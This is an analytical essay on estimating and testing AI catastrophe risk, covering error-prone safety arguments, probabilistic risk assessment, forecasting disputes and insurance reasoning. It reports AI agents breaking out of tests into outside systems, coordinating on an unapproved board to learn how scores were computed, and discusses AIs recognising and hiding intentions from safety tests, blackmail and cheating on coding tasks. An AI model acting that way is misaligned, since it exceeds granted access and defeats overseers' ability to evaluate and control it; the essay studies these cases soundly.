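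To judge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical estimate was that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers go unnoticed, so the true error rate is probably higher.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory of the planet's heat did not include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. In 1954 American weapons designers knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and a bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

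Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had put this risk at less than 2 in a billion per year for one American collider. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent.

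The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected the argument, they estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, may be small.

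The formula applies to alarming estimates too. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks any analysis of AI risk has a 20 per cent chance of being unsound, and would put the risk at 5 per cent without a sound analysis.

| Risk according to the analysis | Risk after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 73% |

Allowing for possible error raises the reassuring estimate about 10,000-fold. It lowers the alarming estimate by less than a fifth, although the chance of escaping harm rises from 10 to 27 per cent. Both estimates move toward what the reader would have believed without them.

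The result therefore depends heavily on that 5 per cent. A reader who would otherwise put the risk at 50 per cent can't get below 10 per cent, however reassuring the analysis. One who would otherwise put it at 0.1 per cent gets 0.02 per cent from the same analysis. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, suggested that this helps explain why estimates of AI risk vary so widely. Some people seem to start near 50 per cent and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while others start low and need evidence to raise it. He also suspected that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. They might start at 10 per cent for both climate change and AI, then become less worried about climate change because it is easier to study. He thought it could still be rational to worry more about AI, since nobody has been able to rule out the worst outcomes.

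A reader should count doubts about the knowledge assumption only once. If the tree already gives the AI a 0.7 chance of failing to learn about the clerk, lowering P(A) for the same reason would count that doubt twice. But if the author assumed that the AI knows about the clerk, the reader's doubts about that should lower P(A).

Ord and colleagues answered the common objection that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They argued that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also recommended finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

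### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for applying PRA to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start with four groups of characteristics. Capabilities are what a system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers fields such as biology or human psychology. Affordances are the system's means of acting, such as internet access. Impact domains are the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could harm.

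The workbook grades knowledge of each field from 1 to 9. For public security, a system at level 1 processes data without understanding it, one at level 4 can apply standard procedures, and one at level 9 surpasses humanity's collective understanding. An assessor can therefore say how much knowledge a scenario needs instead of writing that the AI "understands people". But the scale mostly measures general expertise. Access to a particular clerk's emails would count as an affordance, so the assessor has to consider both the AI's knowledge level and its access to find out whether it could fool her. The workbook has a table for such combinations.

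For each characteristic, the assessor holds everything else fixed and asks what harm would become possible if that one rose to its highest plausible level. This is a good way to find out which scenarios depend on knowledge, but the assessor has to estimate separately how likely a system is to reach that level.

The assessor then traces the steps from the characteristic to the harm, working both forward from the AI and backward from the damage. In a simple case, the probability is:

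P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse|capability exists) × P(harm|misuse)

Suppose the scenario is a wave of AI-written invoice fraud that costs firms at least $10 million in a year. Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05 gives 0.02, or 1 in 50.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for likelihood bands rather than exact probabilities. Most bands cover a factor of ten, so a likelihood of 1 in 50, for example, goes in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. The workbook converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

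The wide bands make some assumptions harmless. If the assessor took the capability for granted instead of giving it a probability of 0.8, the result would be 1 in 40, which is in the same band. If the capability's true probability were 0.08, the assumption would move the result from 1 in 500 to 1 in 40, which is one band higher. But an assessor who knows only the band for each step will learn much less, because three steps that each have a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 could have a product anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1.

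Assessors have to write down their evidence and assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor can use this as partial evidence about one step, after considering how closely the tests resembled real use. When team members disagree, they compare their reasons, and if their estimates still differ, the workbook uses the highest.

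That rule tends to exaggerate the risk from any one scenario, but another can hide risk. The workbook reports the most serious scenario for each group of characteristics without combining the scenarios, even though many unlikely ones can add up to a serious risk. It does count them all, so a careful reader can notice when there are many.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate when the harm has never happened. The workbook they published was an early version that users had only begun to test. It may be most useful for finding the steps that contribute most to the risk and can be fixed, which is also the use of the reactor study that lasted. In the invoice example, halving the chance that the bank misses a false payment halves the risk, whether the original figure was 1 in 50 or 1 in 500.

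### Should governments use the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that three ways of justifying such an estimate all fail.

An inductive estimate comes from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

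A deductive estimate comes from a reliable theory. For example, scientists can observe how often small asteroids hit the Earth, extrapolate to large ones and use physics to work out the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

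Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on ordinary forecasts reveals little about a forecaster's skill with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. They calculate that a standard scoring rule would need about 100 million forecasts to reliably identify the better one.

This calculation exaggerates the difficulty. The two imaginary forecasters predict different events, and only 1 per cent of those events are rare enough to reveal the difference between them. A test that used only rare events would be much quicker. If someone correctly gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one happens. If each event's true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and the forecaster will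 look far too pessimistic. But a forecaster who passed such a test on dam failures and plane crashes might still be wrong about AI, so finding a reference class is still a problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of certain AI models, owes them a justification based on more than a guess. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to people making the forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

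One reader commented on the essay that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is low but not if it is high. These objections are strong against their confidence about restrictions but weaker against their demand for justification, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom.

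*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of scepticism with the case of *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When people have to choose, doing nothing is one of the options, and they must compare it with the others using whatever rough probabilities experts can supply. But the engineers knew a lot about rockets and had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Their case shows that people can make useful estimates without a long record of disasters, but not that they can do so without closely related experience.

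Ord and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of reference classes. Although there is no record of AI extinctions, there is a record of how often scientific arguments turn out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is mistaken, and Ord and colleagues agree that estimating that chance requires a separate argument. Retraction rates can support such an argument, but they are much better evidence about the chance that an analysis is wrong, P(not A), than about the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong.

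The objection is also much stronger against a single probability of extinction than against some branches of a tree. Fraud investigators have records of how often firms pay false invoices, and researchers can test whether an AI persuades people or finds out who they are. The knowledge branch is one of the easier ones to measure. The branches that lead from one successful deception to a permanent loss of human control are much harder to measure, and if their probabilities are guesses, the product is partly a guess too. An author can still publish the measured branches and give a range for the rest, as Lewis and colleagues recommended for reactors.

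### What an average can hide

Even a correct average can be a poor guide to what to do. One forecaster of AI risk gave the example of someone buying a house in a neighbourhood where some of the wiring is faulty. The estate agent says that a house there has a 10 per cent chance of catching fire in any year. Then a builder explains that an electrician called Smith did terrible work, and that a house Smith wired has a 50 per cent chance of catching fire each year, while any other house has a 1 per cent chance.

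No house in the neighbourhood has a 10 per cent risk. For the average to be 10 per cent, Smith must have wired about 18 per cent of the houses:

0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

The owner of an ordinary house needs to do little, while the owner of one of Smith's should replace the wiring or sell. Expensive precautions suited to a 10 per cent risk would be excessive for most of the houses and inadequate for the rest. The buyer should first find out who did the wiring.

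The difference also affects longer forecasts. If every house had a 10 per cent risk each year, the chance of at least one fire in five years would be 41 per cent. With the mixture of houses, it is about 22 per cent, because the fires are concentrated in the houses that Smith wired.

A critic replied that AI risk may differ from the fire risk of houses. Each house has a definite physical condition that determines how likely it is to burn, but it isn't clear that the world has a definite chance of an AI disaster. There may only be degrees of belief, in which case the forecaster should combine them into one probability. The critic is right that someone who has to bet today on a single year, and can learn nothing more, needs only the combined probability of 10 per cent. But someone who can investigate first needs to know which facts would change that probability. Treating the most common case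 as the overall risk is also a mistake. Most of the houses have a 1 per cent risk, but a buyer who doesn't know who did the wiring still faces 10 per cent.

The invoice tree has the same structure. Its average risk of 0.37 per cent combines a risk of 1 per cent when the AI acquires the knowledge with a risk of 0.1 per cent when it doesn't. Suppose the main difference between the two cases is whether a firm lets its AI read the clerk's emails. A manager can check that in an afternoon and withdraw the access if the AI doesn't need it.

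## What would count as evidence against a scenario

It is much harder to check whether an AI that doesn't exist yet could fool the clerk, and critics often complain that no observation could prove a risk scenario wrong.

### "Some AI could" and "every AI will"

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. One black swan would also prove the statement that there is a black swan somewhere, but years of searching without finding one would not refute it, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

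| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some future AI could fool this clerk | One AI that fools her | Nothing, because a later AI might succeed |
| Every AI trained on human writing will fool this clerk if it tries | Nothing short of trying them all | One that tries and fails |
| An AI will fool this clerk by the end of 2028 | One that fools her by then | The end of 2028, if none has |

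A claim that some AI could do something is enough to answer a person who says it is impossible, which is how Yudkowsky used the AI-box experiment. It becomes a forecast only when the author adds a date or a probability. Sceptics make irrefutable claims too, such as "AI could still turn out to be harmless". A bolder claim, such as "No AI will ever understand people", is easy to test.

The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about every superintelligence, so it would be false if someone built one and people survived. But if the claim is true, nobody will be left to learn from the test, so critics want predictions they can check earlier.

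Another philosopher, Imre Lakatos, thought scientists rarely give up a theory because of one failed prediction, and are often right not to. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where he had told them to look. Le Verrier later explained a drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet he proposed. Einstein accounted for the drift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

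Lakatos judged a repair to a theory by whether it led to new predictions and whether some of them came true. Suppose someone expected AI to be socially inept, then met a fluent chatbot and decided that it was only imitating people. This repair is reasonable if it leads to a new prediction, for example that the chatbot will fail in social situations unlike any in its training data. If the person keeps explaining away each success, the theory no longer predicts anything.

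### Which hypothesis makes the evidence likelier?

Evidence seldom refutes a hypothesis outright. By Bayes' rule, it supports one hypothesis over a rival if it is likelier under the first than under the second:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence|hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence|rival)

Suppose that in 2015 a reader thought there was a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a general-purpose AI would learn how people behave from their writing. The rival hypothesis was that it would stay socially inept unless engineers programmed it otherwise. The reader later learns that an AI limited to human typing speed tied with coached champion debaters. If this had a probability of 0.5 under the hypothesis and 0.02 under its rival, the new odds are:

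(1 ÷ 4) × (0.5 ÷ 0.02) = 6.25

The probability has risen from 20 to 86 per cent. If the AI had lost badly instead, the same reader should have lowered it to about 11 per cent. The probabilities are invented, but writing them down commits the reader to an answer for either result.

A hypothesis that is easy to refute isn't more probable for that reason. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. If the coin is fair, one toss has a 50 per cent chance of refuting the second view and can't refute the first, but nobody should assume that a coin found in the street always lands heads.

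### The 2015 quarrel over thought experiments

Mark Friedenbach ran a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays before he wrote *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*. He agreed with the forum's stated principles, such as the advice in LessWrong's *Empiricism* to ask "which experiences to anticipate" instead of which beliefs to profess. But he thought the essays endorsed empiricism without practicing it, and drew firm conclusions about quantum physics and AI from thought experiments alone.

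One argument he criticized was that people could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a person. He answered that nobody can picture the 11-dimensional space of string theory, yet physicists can reason about it with mathematics. People might reason about a superintelligence in the same way.

Friedenbach wanted researchers to study AI the way scientists had studied asteroids. When scientists realised that an asteroid could devastate the Earth, they listed what they didn't know and set out to measure it. They built telescopes to find the orbits, collected meteorites and sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles on test ranges to estimate the damage. They also crashed a probe into a comet. (In 2022 NASA crashed one into the asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.) Friedenbach wanted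 AI researchers to find out how AI systems form their goals and which ways of confining them work.

John Maxwell replied that Friedenbach was himself reasoning by analogy, from asteroids to AI. He also pointed out that some experiments are impossible, since nobody can compare universes that contain MIRI with universes that don't. He warned that people who insist on experiments may study whatever is easy to test and neglect what matters.

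The asteroid model was hard to apply to AI in 2015 because the AIs in the scenarios did not exist. Researchers can now run many of the experiments Friedenbach wanted, so his advice has become more useful. But a weak AI may not be a good guide to a powerful one, whereas asteroids that miss the Earth obey the same laws as those that hit it.

Friedenbach then narrowed his complaint to thought experiments. He accepted comparisons between similar cases, but said thought experiments were not evidence and nobody should change a belief because of one. Einstein's thought experiments had helped readers notice a problem with the old physics, but observations had proved him right. Friedenbach recommended that anyone impressed by a thought experiment first check whether their existing beliefs were consistent and whether they had overlooked any data. If that didn't settle the question, they should look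 for an experiment. If they couldn't find one, they should act as though they didn't know the answer.

A participant called Valentine objected that choosing a hypothesis to test already involves changing its probability. There are too many hypotheses to test them all, so anyone who picks one for a reason must think it likelier than most. Someone else illustrated this with invented numbers. The odds against a hypothesis start at 9,999,999 to 1, fall to 99 to 1 when a scientist decides it is worth testing, and become 1 to 99 after the experiment. The scientist's thinking changes the odds by a factor of about 101,000, and the experiment changes them by a factor of 9,801. This example assumes that the scientist thought well, but a crank can make the same leap just as confidently for no good reason.

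Another participant asked whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone who knows nothing about primes might put the probability at 50 per cent. But only about one number in 15 is prime at that size, which lowers the probability to 7 per cent, and noticing that the number doesn't divide by 2, 3 or 5 raises it to 25 per cent. Both adjustments take only thought. Friedenbach replied that mathematics was a special case, and that questions about the real world need evidence from outside our heads. The philosopher John Norton describes a similar idea in *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024), where he says that the unique capacity of experience to inform us of contingent facts, those that could have been otherwise, motivates empiricism.

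By the end, the two sides agreed more than they seemed to. Valentine gave several examples of people who missed the obvious conclusion from what they knew, including the doctors who ignored Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that washing their hands saved patients. Friedenbach said he favoured this kind of reasoning because it started from data. Valentine thought that worries about AI also started from data and merely followed the implications further. They still disagreed about how far someone can reason beyond the data before the conclusion needs a check.

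Another problem is that some questions can't be tested yet. One participant in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* argued that people often have to act long before science gives an answer, and that even choosing which studies to fund requires guessing their results.

Friedenbach, writing about brain preservation, knew of no experiment that could show whether a person would survive if a laboratory recorded all the information in their brain but destroyed the brain. He therefore preferred freezing the brain, which he thought would work whichever theory of survival was true. The same reasoning would favour precautions against AI that are worth taking whether or not the worst scenarios are realistic.

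### Predictions short of disaster

The argument came up again in 2024, after MIRI announced that it would campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI. A critic wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20 per cent. He thought anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict something new before the disaster, and that MIRI had made no such prediction in 20 years.

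Yudkowsky answered such complaints by saying that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps along the way. This is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. But physicists know this because they have observed many atoms decay. The critic accepted a similar example from chemistry and said that nobody had comparable grounds for predicting an endpoint in AI. Another participant observed that forecasts of the climate in 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be in the meantime.

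Defenders said that the predictions had existed all along and had come true. One compared the situation to a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Some people predicted that the fire would spread, the room would get hotter and the dog would die, while others predicted that the fire would go out. Now that the room is hot, the second group says that the dog will be fine and calls the prediction of its death unfalsifiable. The defender said that people worried about AI had correctly predicted that general AI was possible within our lifetimes and that it would act as an agent rather than a tool.

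The same defender argued that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival, so if two theories make the same predictions until the last moment, neither is more testable than the other. A critic disagreed, using the example of two claims, that a prophet will one day return and that he never will. His return would refute the second claim, but no amount of waiting would refute the first. The defender replied that each day he doesn't return is slight evidence against the first claim. The defender is right according to Bayes' rule, but if the prophet could come at any time in the next million years, a century of waiting hardly changes the odds.

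The record of predictions is mixed. One participant extracted several claims from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, including that an AI could earn money and be charismatic. The participant thought these claims had aged very well but were unfalsifiable, because they were about what some AI could do. If the AIs of 2025 had lacked charisma, a later one might still have had it. Critics also pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and had played down neural networks and the importance of computing power. Neural networks that need enormous amounts of computing power have since become the leading kind of AI.

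The successes are good evidence that AI can become very capable, but weak evidence that it will be hostile, because many people who expected AI to be capable also expected it to be safe.

### Do tests on weak systems carry over?

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book revived Friedenbach's complaint. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book's argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) gave the most detailed version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They wrote that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about superintelligence, not earlier systems.

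Yudkowsky and Soares say that the difficulty of testing their scenario comes from the subject, not from their theory. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish AIs that are too weak to kill everyone from AIs that could. Developers can safely test only the weak ones, but it is the strong ones that must not want to kill everyone. They compare this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would be a good dictator of a country by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up. Developers could trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to seize power, but they would then be testing an AI foolish enough to believe them.

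The other example is Newton's physics, which made accurate predictions for two centuries. Anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would still have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies such as the drift in Mercury's orbit.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), called this way of thinking "anti empirical" because no success with current AI seemed able to change it. He expected AI to improve gradually. His version of the story has many Bobs, each more capable than the last, who work as interns, then managers, then mayors. For the danger to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barnett and colleagues similarly place Microsoft midway between a harmless tool and a conqueror, since nobody could easily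 shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through this middle range, where people can find and fix problems.

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and a failure that kills them. Another participant described a case where the gap would be especially wide. Suppose AIs can reliably hide bad intentions at a certain level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study dishonest AIs only while they were still bad at hiding their intentions, and might learn the wrong lessons.

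A calculation helps separate what is right in this argument from what would merely protect a theory. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI has harmful aims, and that an AI without such aims passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that an AI with them passes 90 per cent of the time if it usually recognises the test, and 10 per cent if the test fools it.

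| Kind of test | Chance of harmful aims if the AI passes | Chance of harmful aims if the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| The AI usually recognises it | 18.5% | 71% |
| It usually fools the AI | 2.5% | 96% |

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a real limit on what people can learn from an AI's good behaviour. When the AI can recognise a test, passing it is very weak evidence of safety. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a fund in which every investor who withdrew after two years received 144 per cent of their stake. An honest fund would pay this much, but so would a swindler hoping to attract more money.

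But passing the test still lowers the probability a little. The reader's probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the 20 per cent that the reader started with. Anyone who would worry more after a failure must therefore worry at least slightly less after a pass. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in an experiment and cheating on coding tasks as support for their theory, but treat friendly behaviour as little evidence against it. Under their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares can give failures more weight than successes, but they must still give successes some weight. If the behaviour of weak AIs were no guide to that of strong ones, bad behaviour by weak AIs would not support the theory either.

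Nobody has established how often results carry over to new conditions. One of Yudkowsky's critics remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Newton's physics shows that a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions, but not that this is common. Barak suggested studying which safety methods keep working as models become more capable. Researchers can check this with each new generation of models, but they can't check it in advance for the first AI that could take over.

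Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change his opponents' expectations. One answered that he would be more hopeful if models almost never failed safety tests on tasks within their ability, or if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, works. He said that neither would probably change his overall view. Someone else warned that developers might reduce the visible failures without fixing the cause, which would make the remaining failures harder to detect. A low failure rate would therefore be stronger evidence if it held up on tests that the developers hadn't trained the model to pass.

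### Scoring the forecasts

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini has urged people on all sides to make "refutable, calibrated predictions" about what AI will and won't be able to do in a few years. If a forecaster is well calibrated, then, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely will happen. A common measure of forecast error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 5 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, while someone who gave it a 40 per cent chance scores 0.36.

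For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

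Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that neither group expected to learn by 2030. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity in that time at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Some of the sceptics' confidence about this century seems to have come from expecting AI to develop slowly.

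That expectation has done badly since. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September.

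These misses are less independent than they look. If AI progresses faster than people expect, forecasts of its test scores, its usefulness and its makers' revenue will all tend to be too low. The misses are still a reason to trust superforecasters less when they say that an AI won't soon have some ability, which makes the knowledge assumption easier to defend. But the misses don't show how AIs will use their abilities, or whether people will keep control of the AIs.

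### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 AI agents entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

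*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Their instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

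| Step in a risk scenario | What the incidents add |
|---|---|
| An AI is skilled enough to break into outside systems | Strong support, since it happened several times |
| An AI does something its developers did not want | Strong support |
| Many AIs cooperate without permission | Strong support from the OpenAI case |
| People make a mistake that gives an AI more access than they intended | A precedent, but not a measure of how often it happens |
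| An AI pursues a lasting aim of its own and hides it | Little support, because the apparent motives concerned the tests |
| An AI understands the people it has to deceive | Little support, because the main evidence is about skill with software |
| An AI stays in control after people respond | None |

The incidents are strong evidence against the view that AIs would stay within the limits their developers set. They help much less in choosing between Barak's view and Yudkowsky's, because both made such events fairly likely. Barak expected accidents well before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky expected AIs to do things that nobody intended. What happens next could be more informative. If developers learn from the incidents and later models stop behaving this way even in unfamiliar conditions, that will support Barak. If developers prevent one kind of break-in and more capable models find another,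 that will support Yudkowsky.

The break-ins also only partly answer the Forecasting Research Institute's question. Entering a company's systems may help an AI copy itself and gain resources, but it doesn't show that the AI could survive people's attempts to shut it down.

### What would count against the knowledge assumption?

Nobody could refute the claim that some future AI might learn enough about people. But a narrower claim can fail: that the general-purpose AIs of the next few years will have the knowledge a particular scenario needs, or be able to get it in time. Good behaviour would not count against this claim, because an AI can understand people without wanting to harm them. The following observations would:

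- Specialists write new exam questions after a model's training has ended, and the model does far worse on them than on old questions of the same difficulty. This would suggest that it had memorised answers and knew fewer recorded facts and skills than its scores implied.
- Models forecast the results of new social experiments no better than someone who always predicts no effect.
- An AI's lead over human persuaders disappears when people have something substantial to lose, such as their job, instead of a rating to give or a small bonus to share.
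- An AI with ordinary access to a firm's files and email still can't work out after three months who approves the invoices, although most new employees know within a week.
- In realistic trials, staff usually become suspicious of an AI's questions, and report them, before it has learned enough to deceive anyone.
- Developers start to build their most capable AIs without human writing, and these AIs remain poor at predicting people even after they have had plenty of emails to read.

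## Insurance reasoning about technologies not yet built

Governments and companies may have to choose precautions before anyone can make such observations. People often compare this choice to buying insurance, but they use the comparison to make two different arguments. Some people reason like a householder, who thinks it is worth paying to guard against a large loss even if the loss is unlikely and nobody can say how it would happen. Others reason like an underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price. They argue that nobody can cover a risk until someone has described it in a detailed scenario and priced it.

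### Why a householder pays more than the expected loss

Suppose a woman has a house worth $300,000 and savings of $100,000, and the house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. Her expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

0.001 × $300,000 = $300

An insurer also has to cover its costs, so it might charge $450. On average she loses $150 a year by buying the policy.

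Buying it can still be sensible, because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested measuring the usefulness of wealth by its logarithm, which makes losing half of it equally bad for a rich person and a poor one. The most she should pay, m, is then the premium that leaves her equally well off, on average, with the policy or without it:

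ln(400,000 − m) = 0.999 × ln(400,000) + 0.001 × ln(100,000)

This gives about $554 as the most she should pay, so a premium of $450 is a good deal for her. A billionaire with the same house should pay less than five cents above the expected loss of $300. Caution is worth more to people who could lose most of what they have.

The insurer can take the risk because it covers many houses. If it insures 100,000 houses and their fires are independent, it can expect about 100 fires a year. In most years the number will be between 80 and 120, and the premiums would pay for 150.

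A woman with fire insurance doesn't have to say whether a fire would start in faulty wiring, a chimney or a pan of oil. Leaving this out doesn't give her a reason to cancel the policy. By the same reasoning, a person can want protection against advanced AI without describing how it would take over or how it came to understand people.

A householder can insure against fire without predicting the details of the loss, but she needs a probability, which she can get from the record of house fires. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that this doesn't justify inaction, since people can sometimes predict a disaster before it has happened for the first time. But they need some grounds for the prediction, so an argument for insuring against an AI catastrophe can leave out the details as long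 as it gives reasons for thinking the catastrophe likely enough to matter.

### When nobody is left to be paid

Fire insurance pays for a new house after a fire but doesn't prevent the fire, and a payout is no help after human extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview with a law professor, the host Daniel Filan raised the same problem with lawsuits, because it is too late to sue an AI company once it has destroyed the world.

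The money therefore has to go on prevention, which is more like buying a smoke alarm than a policy. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁, it saves on average:

(p₀ − p₁) × L

The householder could work out the value of her policy from the probability of a fire and the size of her loss. To value a precaution, someone also has to estimate how well it works.

*Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, from the investor's newsletter klementoninvesting, uses life insurance to estimate what precautions against AI risk are worth. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of dying over the next ten years would pay about $10,000 a year for $10 million of life insurance. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity in the same period and each life is worth $10 million, precautions that halved the risk would be worth $5,000 per person per year. That is between 5 and 6 per cent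 of what the American economy produces. Precautions that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worth $100, and any that increased it would have negative value.

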